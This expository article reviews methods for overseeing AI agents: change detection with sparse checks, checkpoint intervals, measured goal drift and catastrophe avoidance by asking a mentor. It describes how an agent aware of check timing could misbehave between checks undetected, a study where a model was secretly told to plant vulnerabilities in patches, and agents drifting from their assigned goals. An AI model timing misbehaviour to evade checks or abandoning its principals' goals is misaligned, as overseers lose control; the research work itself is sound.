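A second algorithm works for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension. It keeps all the rules that still fit the checks reasonably well and checks an action only if those rules disagree about it. Its error rate is again about √(dΔ), but its check rate is θ√(dΔ), ignoring logarithms. The factor θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how large the region of disagreement is among nearly identical rules. If θ is small, the overseer needs few checks, but in the worst case θ is so large that the algorithm checks every action.

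The same analysis covers sudden jumps. Since the first algorithm starts over with each batch, a jump causes mistakes in at most about one batch, or √(d/Δ) actions. With batches of 10,000 actions, 20 jumps could add 200,000 mistakes, far more than the gradual drift does. An overseer who expects jumps should therefore use shorter batches. With about 700 actions per batch, the total with 20 jumps falls to roughly 28,000 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Shorter batches require more checks, because each batch needs its own.

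All of this requires the overseer to know the drift rate. When the overseer doesn't know it, another of Hanneke and colleagues' methods picks the window from the data. Roughly, it uses the longest run of recent results that a single rule can explain with only a few errors. It does almost as well as it would if given the drift rate, but it needs the truth about every action.

The agent's total drift limits how far more checks can reduce errors. For linear rules with two features, Hanneke and colleagues prove that the error rate can be guaranteed to shrink toward zero only if total drift grows more slowly than the number of actions, so an agent that drifts at a steady rate will always cause some errors. In the proof, the perfect rule moves or stays put at random before each action, so even a complete record of the past doesn't reveal where it is now.

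### Watching for a change

Continuous learning is wasteful if the agent rarely changes. The overseer may prefer to keep one rule and look for evidence that it no longer fits. Statisticians call this quickest change detection, and it began as a way to monitor factories. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. They are simple but slow to detect small changes, because they ignore earlier measurements. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which adds up the evidence from successive measurements.

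Say the agent's bad rate is normally 0.1% and the overseer wants to know if it rises to 1%. Each check changes a running score by the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at the higher rate:

- A bad action is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 10, or 2.30.
- An acceptable action is slightly less likely, so it subtracts 0.00905.
- If the score falls below zero, the overseer resets it to zero.
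- If it reaches a threshold b, the overseer raises an alarm.

In symbols, C is the score, f₀ and f₁ are the probabilities of the result x before and after the change, and

Cₙ₊₁ = max(0, Cₙ + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))).

*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that the sum tends to fall before the change and rise after it. Here it falls by an average of 0.0067 per check before the change and rises by 0.0141 afterward.

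CUSUM resets its sum to zero whenever it would turn negative, so that a long good record can't hide a later change. Without the reset, the sum would be about −81 after 9,000 clean checks. If the bad rate then rose to 1%, the sum would need about 5,800 more checks just to get back to zero.

A lower threshold gives quicker alarms but more false ones. The usual constraint is a minimum average time before a false alarm, and setting the threshold b to ln(1/α) guarantees an average of at least 1/α checks. The delay after a real change is then about b divided by the average rise per check. Gary Lorden proved that, as false alarms become very rare, no method can have a much shorter worst-case delay, and George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. Lorden's measure takes the worst moment for the change and the worst results before it. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder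 measure that also takes the worst moment but averages over the earlier results.

Suppose the overseer accepts one false alarm per ten million actions on average. If they check every action, the threshold is 16.1 and the delay is about 1,100 actions. If they check 1% at random, they make only 100,000 checks per ten million actions, so the threshold can be lower, at 11.5. They then need about 820 checks to detect the change, which takes about 82,000 actions. The agent commits about 820 bad actions in that time, compared with 11 under full checking.

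So random checks at rate q multiply the delay by about 1/q, because each check provides as much evidence as before but the overseer waits 1/q times as long for it. The factor here is about 70 instead of 100 because the threshold is lower, and it approaches 100 as the overseer allows fewer false alarms.

### Skipping checks after good results

Random checks ignore what the overseer has just learned. After a clean check at a low score, another check right away is unlikely to be useful. After a bad result, it could be very useful. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, build this into CUSUM with an algorithm called DE-CuSum:

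1. Check every action while the score is zero or higher, and update it as in CUSUM.
2. If the score falls below zero, leave it there and stop checking.
3. Add a small constant μ to the score for each skipped action. When it gets back to zero, start checking again.
4. Raise an alarm if the score passes the threshold.

The idea comes from their earlier work on a version where the overseer knows how likely a change is at each moment. There, the probability that the agent has already changed creeps up while nobody is looking, and the overseer resumes checking once it is high enough. The constant μ plays the same part when the overseer doesn't know that probability. If D₀ is the average amount by which a check lowers the score before the change, the long-run check rate is approximately

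μ/(μ + D₀).

For a check rate of 1% in the example, μ is about 0.00007. The overseer then skips 133 actions after a clean check at a score of zero. After a bad one, they check at least the next 255 actions, even if all of those are acceptable.

Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that this algorithm never has more false alarms than CUSUM with the same threshold, and that its delay is longer by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the threshold. As false alarms become rarer, both delays grow, so the extra delay from skipping checks shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the total delay.

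The constant can still be large. Here is a rough calculation for the example, with one false alarm per ten million actions:

| Method | Check rate before the change | Delay in actions | Bad actions before the alarm | Added delay if false alarms must be ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on every action | 100% | 1,100 | 11 | 160 |
| CUSUM on random checks | 1% | 82,000 | 820 | 16,400 |
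| DE-CuSum | 1% | 15,500 | 155 | 160 |

DE-CuSum takes about a fifth as long as random checks to detect the change, but about 14 times as long as full checking. Nearly all of its delay is the wait for the first bad result, because the overseer checks only one action in 134 until then. After that, it is about as fast as full checking, which is why stricter limits on false alarms add so little delay.

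Both methods with a 1% check rate make around 800 checks between the change and the alarm. With DE-CuSum, most of these checks come in one burst, so a review team would need to examine several hundred consecutive actions at short notice. An automated reviewer could probably do this more easily than people could.

Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations used much higher check rates, on random numbers from a bell curve whose mean rose from 0 to 0.75. When DE-CuSum used half of the observations, its delay was only slightly longer than CUSUM's, and considerably shorter than when a coin toss decided whether to use each observation. With a quarter of the observations, its delay was about six observations longer than CUSUM's, a gap that stayed the same as false alarms became rarer. These results support the theory, but they don't show how the method would perform at a check rate of 1% with rare failures.

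If the checks produce graded scores, the overseer also has to limit the gaps between checks, because a single extremely good score could push the running total so low that checks stop for a very long time. Banerjee and Veeravalli point out that without such a limit, DE-CuSum's worst-case delay by Lorden's measure is infinite. They solve this by setting a floor below zero for the running total. When a check shows only "acceptable" or "bad", one clean result can't lower the total by much, so no gap in the example exceeds 133 actions.

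### When the size of the change is unknown

CUSUM and DE-CuSum both require the overseer to specify in advance how the agent will behave after the change. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024) relax this requirement in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*. The overseer specifies a range of possible changes and designs the algorithm for the one that is hardest to detect, called the least favorable law. If the overseer wants to detect any bad rate of 1% or more, the least favorable law is a bad rate of exactly 1%. Hou and colleagues prove that, as false alarms become rarer, no method with the same limits on false alarms and checks has a shorter delay for the worst change in the range.

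Larger changes take less time to detect with the same settings. If the bad rate jumps to 5%, the delay in the example falls from 15,500 actions to about 2,700. Smaller changes may go unnoticed. At a bad rate below about 0.39%, the score still tends to fall, so an agent whose bad rate has tripled from 0.1% to 0.3% would set off an alarm only by chance. An overseer who cares about changes of that size has to design the test to detect them and accept a longer delay.

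In simulations with bell-curve data, the robust version of DE-CuSum used half of the observations and had almost the same delay as a robust CUSUM that used them all. The delay grew with fewer observations but stayed shorter than with coin-toss sampling. Hou and colleagues also tested the method on daily COVID-19 cases in two US counties in 2020, with random noise added. It raised the alarm within a week of the first significant rise, as did the version that used every day's data. Coin-toss sampling also detected both outbreaks and was especially quick in one county. Two outbreaks are too few to rank the methods, and a pandemic is a much larger change than most overseers look for.

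### Changes that don't wait for a gap

All these results assume that the agent's behavior does not depend on the checks. Hanneke and colleagues fix the whole path of the perfect rule before the first action. In change detection, the agent switches from one kind of behavior to another and then keeps the new behavior whether or not anyone checks it.

Lorden's measure covers some unlucky timing. If the change begins right after a clean check, DE-CuSum's delay in the example grows by at most 133 actions. But the guarantee holds only if the new behavior continues when the checks resume. An agent that knew when it had last been checked could misbehave during each gap of 133 actions and stop before the next check. More than 99% of its actions could then be bad without the score ever rising above zero.

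## How long an agent can run between checks: error rates, rollback and measured goal drift

An agent's actions often build on one another. If it picks the wrong date early in a travel booking, the flights, hotel and taxi will all be wrong, even if it makes no further mistakes. In a task like this, a check covers all the work since the last check. If it finds an error, the agent goes back to the last point that passed and tries again. The overseer must decide how many steps the agent may take between checks. Checking often takes more of the overseer's time, but a single error spoils more work when checks are further apart.

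### The checkpoint law

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out the best interval for a simple case. A task has n steps. As long as everything so far is right, the agent gets the next step wrong with probability ε, and after an error all later steps are wrong too. The overseer checks after every k steps. A check is always right and costs c, where one step by the agent costs 1. After a failed check, the agent redoes all k steps. (Assume for now that it can undo every step.)

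1. The agent gets k steps in a row right with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average.
2. Each attempt costs k + c.
3. The task consists of n/k such stretches.

The expected total cost is therefore

**T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k).**

To find the best interval, divide by n, take the logarithm and set the derivative with respect to k to zero. With β = −ln(1 − ε), this gives k² + ck = c/β, so

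k* = (√(c² + 4c/β) − c)/2.

If errors are rare and checks don't add too much overhead, k* is close to √(c/ε). This is because checks add c/k to the overhead per step, repeated work adds about εk, and their sum is smallest when the two are equal.

| Step error ε | Best interval, c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| 1% | 10 | 27 | 62 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 95 | 270 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 311 | 951 |

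When each check takes little work, an agent that is 100 times more reliable can run only about ten times longer between checks. This interval doesn't depend on the length of the task. The number of checks therefore grows in proportion to the run, because the overseer has to catch every error. In label-efficient prediction, a fixed number of checks was enough for a run of any length, because the overseer had to learn a good rule only once. With ε = 0.1% and c = 10, a task of a million steps needs about 11,600 checks, counting repeats. These checks take as much work as 116,000 steps, and the agent also redoes about 100,000 steps.

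The exact interval isn't critical. In this example, halving or doubling it raises the total cost by less than 5%.

The formula resembles a rule J. W. Young derived for how often a computer should save its work in case of a crash. Young's interval is √2 times as long because a crash stops the computer immediately, which wastes half an interval of work on average. An agent that doesn't notice its error continues until the next check and wastes the whole interval.

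This reasoning assumes that each check takes some fixed amount of time, regardless of how many steps it covers. If reading twice as many steps takes twice as long, the overseer saves nothing by waiting, and the best interval is a single step. If a check takes a fixed time v plus η per step, the formula still works with c replaced by v/(1 + η). The best interval is therefore longer for a reviewer who needs a while to get oriented but then reads quickly than for one who has to study each step.

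Quick, imperfect checks can lengthen the interval between thorough ones. Zhao and colleagues give an example where the agent gets 5% of steps wrong and a perfect check costs 2. With perfect checks alone, the best interval is about 5 steps and the average cost per step is 1.81. They then add a quick check of every step, which costs 0.2, misses 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. The perfect checks can then be 51 steps apart, and the average cost per step falls to 1.41.

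### A test on GPT-6 Astra

The same paper tests the law on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 steps. In each step, it multiplied a number of up to 16 digits by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. Zhao and colleagues first measured an error rate of 4.9% per step on separate chains. At that rate, 45% of chains should come out right without any checks, and in a separate test 51 of 100 did.

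They then checked the work with a program that made no errors, setting the price of each check at 1, 4 or 16. The best of the intervals they compared were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted from the earlier data. The third match is weak evidence, because at a price of 16 the predicted costs of checking every 8 and every 16 steps differ by less than 1%.

In a more realistic test, each check counted as 0.874 of a step, the measured amount of work it takes. A selection rule fixed in advance gave a policy of checking every 4 steps, with rollback. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once, well within the target of 10%, and used work equal to 25.2 steps per chain, exactly as forecast. An unchecked chain takes 16 steps, so the policy takes about 58% more work and reduces wrong results from about half of chains to about 1 in 100.

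This task is unusually easy to check because ordinary code merged each group of four calculations into one formula, so checking four steps was no harder than checking one. An overseer reading an agent's log can rarely combine steps this way.

### When people do the checking

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched how eight participants dealt with mistakes by three commercial agents in tasks such as booking travel, editing an image and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check the result. When something was wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. In 5 of the 40 trials, they looked for mistakes but missed an error, so real checks are imperfect.

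Zhou and colleagues built a model from this that adds up the time for checking, finding the error and redoing the work. Unlike in the checkpoint law, the agent repeats only the steps from the first error onward. A program works backward from the last step and finds the best place for the next check from every possible starting point. Each step can have its own error rate and checking time.

In the main study, 48 participants supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They did each kind of task once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but late errors took 4.5% longer.

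Each of these paired trials contained a planted error. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and others would have several. In runs without errors, the extra checks would only take time, so the saving in everyday use could be quite different. The study compared the model's schedule with other intermediate schedules only in simulations, where the model's schedule did slightly better than the best rate of random checks.

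The model schedules fewer checks as the agent becomes more reliable. For a 16-step image-editing task, it places a check after nearly every step if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right. The number of checks drops fast above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remains. A check takes as long as a step in this task, so the checkpoint law would put the interval at about 10 steps for a 99% reliable agent. The model allows a longer interval because less work is lost to each error.

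If some steps are riskier than others, the checks cluster around the riskier ones. In one simulation, the agent got four steps in the middle of the task right only 75% of the time and the others at least 90% of the time, and the model's checks shifted toward those four.

### Do agents err at a constant rate?

The checkpoint law assumes that the error rate is the same at every step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord argued that this describes real agents fairly well. If an agent fails at a constant rate, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, called the half-life. For GPT-6 Astra on the chains above, the half-life would be about 14 steps. Ord measured half-lives in the time a person would need for the task, rather than in steps.

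Ord changed his mind in 2026, after other analysts fitted more flexible curves, and concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. If he is right, an overseer could check less often later in a task. But Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data can't support this conclusion. The data record whether agents finished tasks of different lengths, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate.

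Suppose an agent gets 10% of steps wrong in half of its tasks and 1% in the other half. Its average error rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed, so the average among those still going is 2.2%. The error rate seems to have fallen by more than half, although it didn't change in any task. Ruiqi Zhao proves that, for the standard curves, even perfect data of this kind can't rule out an error rate that rises within each task.

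In four preregistered experiments, Ruiqi Zhao tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the shared steps. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. For at least one of the models, most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. An overseer who measures an agent's error rate on short tasks may therefore check too rarely during a long task, even at its beginning.

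In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reports that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, across more than 10,000 runs by nine mostly small or older models. Mittal interprets this as a rising error rate. But the agents rarely recovered after a first error, so average accuracy would fall even if new errors arrived at a constant rate, because more runs would already be off track. The results are better evidence for the law's assumption that one error spoils what follows than for a rising error rate.

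Other failures are sudden. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it gets stuck in a "meltdown" and rarely recovers. A full context (the text the model can take into account) doesn't seem to cause these breakdowns. Even in the simple calculations that Zhao and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one number to the next. A single error rate still predicted the average costs well but described the individual errors poorly.

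### Measured goal drift

An agent can also carry out every step competently but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in an agent running a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, set its goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent bought and sold stocks each simulated quarter and couldn't serve both goals at once.

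The agent then came under pressure to pursue the other goal. It received news about more successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors, but never a direct instruction to change its goal. Once it began to drift, it read articles praising the new strategy. The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its original goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

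Arike and colleagues tested four models with 20 random seeds each. When the prompt just stated the goal, scores after 30 rounds ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

Longer histories mattered more when the agent had to change course. In another version, it first pursued profits as a temporary means of reducing emissions later, and then had to recognize when to switch. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a first phase of 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong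 ones. An overseer who spot-checks only the actions an agent takes could easily miss such omissions.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift mostly disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

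*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reran the original test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All the newer models showed practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure, but GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

They then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. The goal in the system prompt hadn't changed, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and usually drifted further. Versions that reason before answering resisted better, but some recognized the right goal and still didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal. In a harder version with a 32-round temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds.

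A model's own history can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 rounds, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal.

It is unclear how far these results generalize. In the main handover test, every model continued the same GPT-4o mini run. In a second setting, where the agent decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well after a handover. Menon and colleagues suspect the simpler choices made recovery easier. Real agents also rarely have to choose between two goals while people send them a stream of messages favoring the wrong one.

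Drift also appears in programming. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave three models instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The models tended to violate these instructions more over time, particularly when code comments contained arguments for doing so. Current agents may be more resistant, since GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are well behind the strongest models now in use. The GPT-6 Astra experiments did not test this because they measured calculation errors, not goal drift.

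### What history does to a fixed interval

If an agent's error rate depends on what has happened so far, the overseer can still bound the cost. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the rate always stays between a lower and an upper limit, whatever the history, the expected cost lies between T(k) at the lower limit and T(k) at the upper one. Here is the cost per step for c = 10:

| Steps between checks | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 1% | Error rate 5% |
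|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.22 | 2.87 | 144 |
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.98 | 16 |
| 27 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 2.21 | 3.3 |

An interval that is too short raises the cost moderately, but one that is much too long raises it exponentially, because the agent rarely finishes a stretch without an error. An overseer who doesn't know the error rate should therefore choose an interval near the short end of the plausible range. Checking every 50 steps instead of every 95 raises the cost by only 4% if the error rate is 0.1%, and lowers it by about 30% if the rate is 1%.

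The limits also have to hold after a rollback, and inherited drift makes this doubtful. If the agent's files go back to the last checkpoint but the failed attempt stays in its context, the agent may imitate that attempt. Suppose the agent must complete 95 steps without an error, and its error rate per step is 0.1% on the first attempt but 5% on every later one. It then needs about 13 attempts on average, compared with 1.1 if the rate stays at 0.1%. An overseer can probably avoid much of this by restoring the agent's context along with its files, or by giving the work to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the failed attempt.

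The average error rate alone isn't enough for any such bound. If an agent misunderstands its goal in one run out of a hundred and then fails every attempt, its average error rate looks low, but in that run it will go back and retry forever. The overseer needs a limit on retries, after which someone looks for the cause.

Gradual drift can also get past the checks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift emerges from actions that each look plausible. An overseer who compares the agent's work only with the last checkpoint may approve a small shift at each check, and the agent then continues from the shifted work. The checkpoint law rules this out by assuming that every checkpoint that passes is correct. In practice, the overseer should compare the work with the original instructions each time.

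A fixed interval is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the overseer should adjust it if the error rate changes. If the error rate quadruples, the best interval is about half as long. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the estimated reliability of each kind of step after every success or failure, then recalculating the schedule for the rest of the task. Checks of whole stretches are quite informative about changes in the error rate. With 95 steps between checks, about 9% of checks fail if the error rate is 0.1%, and about 62% fail if it is 1%. Two failures in a row have a probability of less than 1% at the lower rate and 38% at the higher one, so they are a good reason to shorten the interval right away.

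## Mistakes that cannot be undone: why average error is not enough

Rollback works only if the agent's actions can be reversed. It can't help after an agent deletes the only backup or emails customer records to a stranger. Most of the guarantees so far limit average error, so they treat such a mistake like any other. If the average excess loss is 0.001, the overseer can make 1,000 more mistakes in a million actions than the best fixed rule. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls were irreversible. If each extra mistake has the same chance of being irreversible, about eight of the 1,000 will be permanent, and the chance that none will be is about 1 in 3,000.

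Longer runs can lower the average regret while the total grows. If regret grows like √T, a run 100 times longer has a tenth of the average regret but ten times as many mistakes.

### Holding violations to a target rate

Some methods control the average directly. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, present one called Calibrated Collective Oversight, which makes an agent more cautious after it does harm and less cautious after it doesn't:

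1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe baseline, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, also score each action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for it and for the baseline.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness minus λ times the penalty.
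4. The controller learns how much harm the action did, as a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here α is the target rate and η is the step size.

With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful one.

The proof is simple bookkeeping. Over T actions, λ changes by η times the difference between the total loss and αT. Once λ reaches some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the agent always takes the baseline, which does no harm. So λ can never rise above λ̄ + η, and if it starts at λ₀,

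average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. The approach comes from conformal decision theory, which adjusts decisions in response to past errors instead of making assumptions about the data.

Overman and Bayati tested the controller on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the patches. The controller met its 5% target, but 15 of the 300 selected patches still contained a planted vulnerability. Without oversight, 55% did. The selected patches solved 14.3% of the issues, compared with 12.0% for the baseline patches and 29.0% without oversight.

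The method requires the loss from every action the agent takes. The feedback can be late or noisy, because a delay of up to D actions adds only D/T to the bound and random errors average out. But someone still has to judge each action eventually, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that true labels are often sparse. With importance weighting, the overseer could check a random 1% of actions and multiply each observed loss by 100. The same bookkeeping would still bound the expected average loss, with 100 in place of the 1 in the formula. However, the agent would probably swing between long spells of too much and too little caution, because each loss the overseer found would raise λ about 100 times as much.

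Irreversible harm is a more basic problem for this method, because the controller keeps relaxing until something goes wrong. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions.

### When the risks multiply

To limit catastrophes, an overseer has to limit the total risk over the whole run. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) models this risk, defining a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a vehicle crash. In each round, the agent sees a situation and takes an action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole run without one.

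If each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only a 0.005% chance of completing a million actions without one. To raise that chance to 99%, the average risk per action has to be about 1 in 100 million. An overseer would need about 300 million clean checks to confirm a rate that low.

The agent in this model therefore doesn't learn from outcomes at all, and it never observes its payoffs. Instead, it can ask a mentor, which is the overseer's role here. The mentor has a fixed policy and answers with the action it would take. Regret compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best fixed rule:

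regret = ln ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ln ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

where xₜ is the situation, yₜ is the agent's action, π(xₜ) is the mentor's action and μₜ is the payoff. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as the horizon grows, and the share of rounds in which the agent asks to do so too. This may sound impossible, since risk only accumulates during a run. But the agent knows the horizon in advance, so it can be more careful from the start when the run is longer.

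An agent with zero regret is only as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Learning from similar situations

An agent that rarely asks has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do so when the situations are similar, which they call local generalization. Each situation is described by n numbers, and for some constant L, any two situations x and x′ satisfy

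|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Using the mentor's answer for x′ in situation x changes the risk by at most L times the distance between x and x′. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, a similar spot of 3.1 mm is probably safe to ignore too.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. In Plaut and colleagues' counterexample, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a small risk that is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. A coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

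Suppose there are 20,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent can ask 10,000 questions in a million actions. It gets answers for at most half of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it takes about 250,000 risky actions. Each has, on average, a 1 in 80,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, which leaves the agent about a 4% chance of avoiding one, while the mentor would certainly avoid it. With 1,000 questions and 2,000 sections, the agent has practically no chance. Any algorithm that asks about a share of its actions that shrinks to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, if the horizon is long enough.

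### An agent that asks when it is unsure

The counterexample needs a mentor whose policy changes from section to section without any pattern, which no algorithm could learn in ordinary online learning either. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent can avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated in any small region.

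A separate algorithm handles mentor policies such as approving everything below some cutoff between 0 and 1 and blocking everything above it. For a million actions, it could divide the range into 20,000 buckets. The agent asks the mentor the first time a situation falls into a bucket, then reuses the answer. After 50 actions in the same bucket, the agent splits it in half. It keeps the stored answer for the half containing the situation it asked about, and asks a new question only in the other half.

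Only a bucket that contains the cutoff can lead to mistakes. If L is 1, each mistake adds a risk of at most 1/20,000, so 50 of them add at most 0.25%. After the split, the half with the cutoff adds at most 0.125%, and this limit halves with each further split, so the total is at most 0.5%. The agent asks at most one question for each of the 20,000 original buckets. A million actions can fill at most 20,000 buckets, and each split leads to at most one new question, so the agent asks at most about 40,000 questions, or 4% of the number of actions.

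The general algorithm combines weighted rules, as in label-efficient prediction, with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each a weight.
2. In a random share of rounds, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. In the other rounds, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
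4. Among the stored situations in which the mentor chose that same action, find the nearest one. If it is farther away than a distance r, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it.
5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance test limits the added risk from each mistake to Lr. If one number describes each situation and the agent takes a million actions, r is 0.0001 and the agent makes about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The total added risk is about 1%, and the coin-toss questions take up 10% of rounds. With n numbers per situation and T actions, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

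Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, simplify the algorithm and choose r differently. The added risk and the share of rounds with a question are then both of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). Here is that value, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | A million actions | A trillion actions |
|---|---|---|
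| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

The rates worsen quickly as n grows because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with questions. Describing the state of a software project probably takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem guarantees little for a coding agent that starts with no past examples. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect that a set of such examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

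The follow-up shows that the agent can be useful as well as safe. Suppose the first action leads permanently to either high or low reward, and nothing indicates which. No agent can reliably choose well without help. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent that chose badly as successful, because its later actions cannot change its reward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, much as policy regret does. They prove that the same algorithm has regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average loss of reward shrinks toward zero even when actions have permanent effects.

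### Recognizing what is unfamiliar

A random check of 1% of actions stops at most 1% of the bad ones, and none if the check comes after the action. An agent can avoid a mistake it has never made before if it asks the overseer before acting whenever earlier answers don't apply. Safety then depends on whether the agent recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks about them.

Catastrophic situations are hard to recognize if they look like safe ones. The command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a few characters from the one that deletes the only backup. Such cases violate local generalization, and Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, an agent that rarely asks for help can't avoid catastrophe, even when the mentor's policy class has a finite VC dimension.

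Plaut and colleagues answer that similarity depends on how one describes a situation. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not really similar, and a good description would place them far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need to construct this description or know L, as long as it can tell how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about. This answers the mathematical objection but not the practical one, because a detector that places the two delete commands far apart has to detect the difference that makes one of them dangerous. The theorem assumes that the distances are always right, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, a major open problem.

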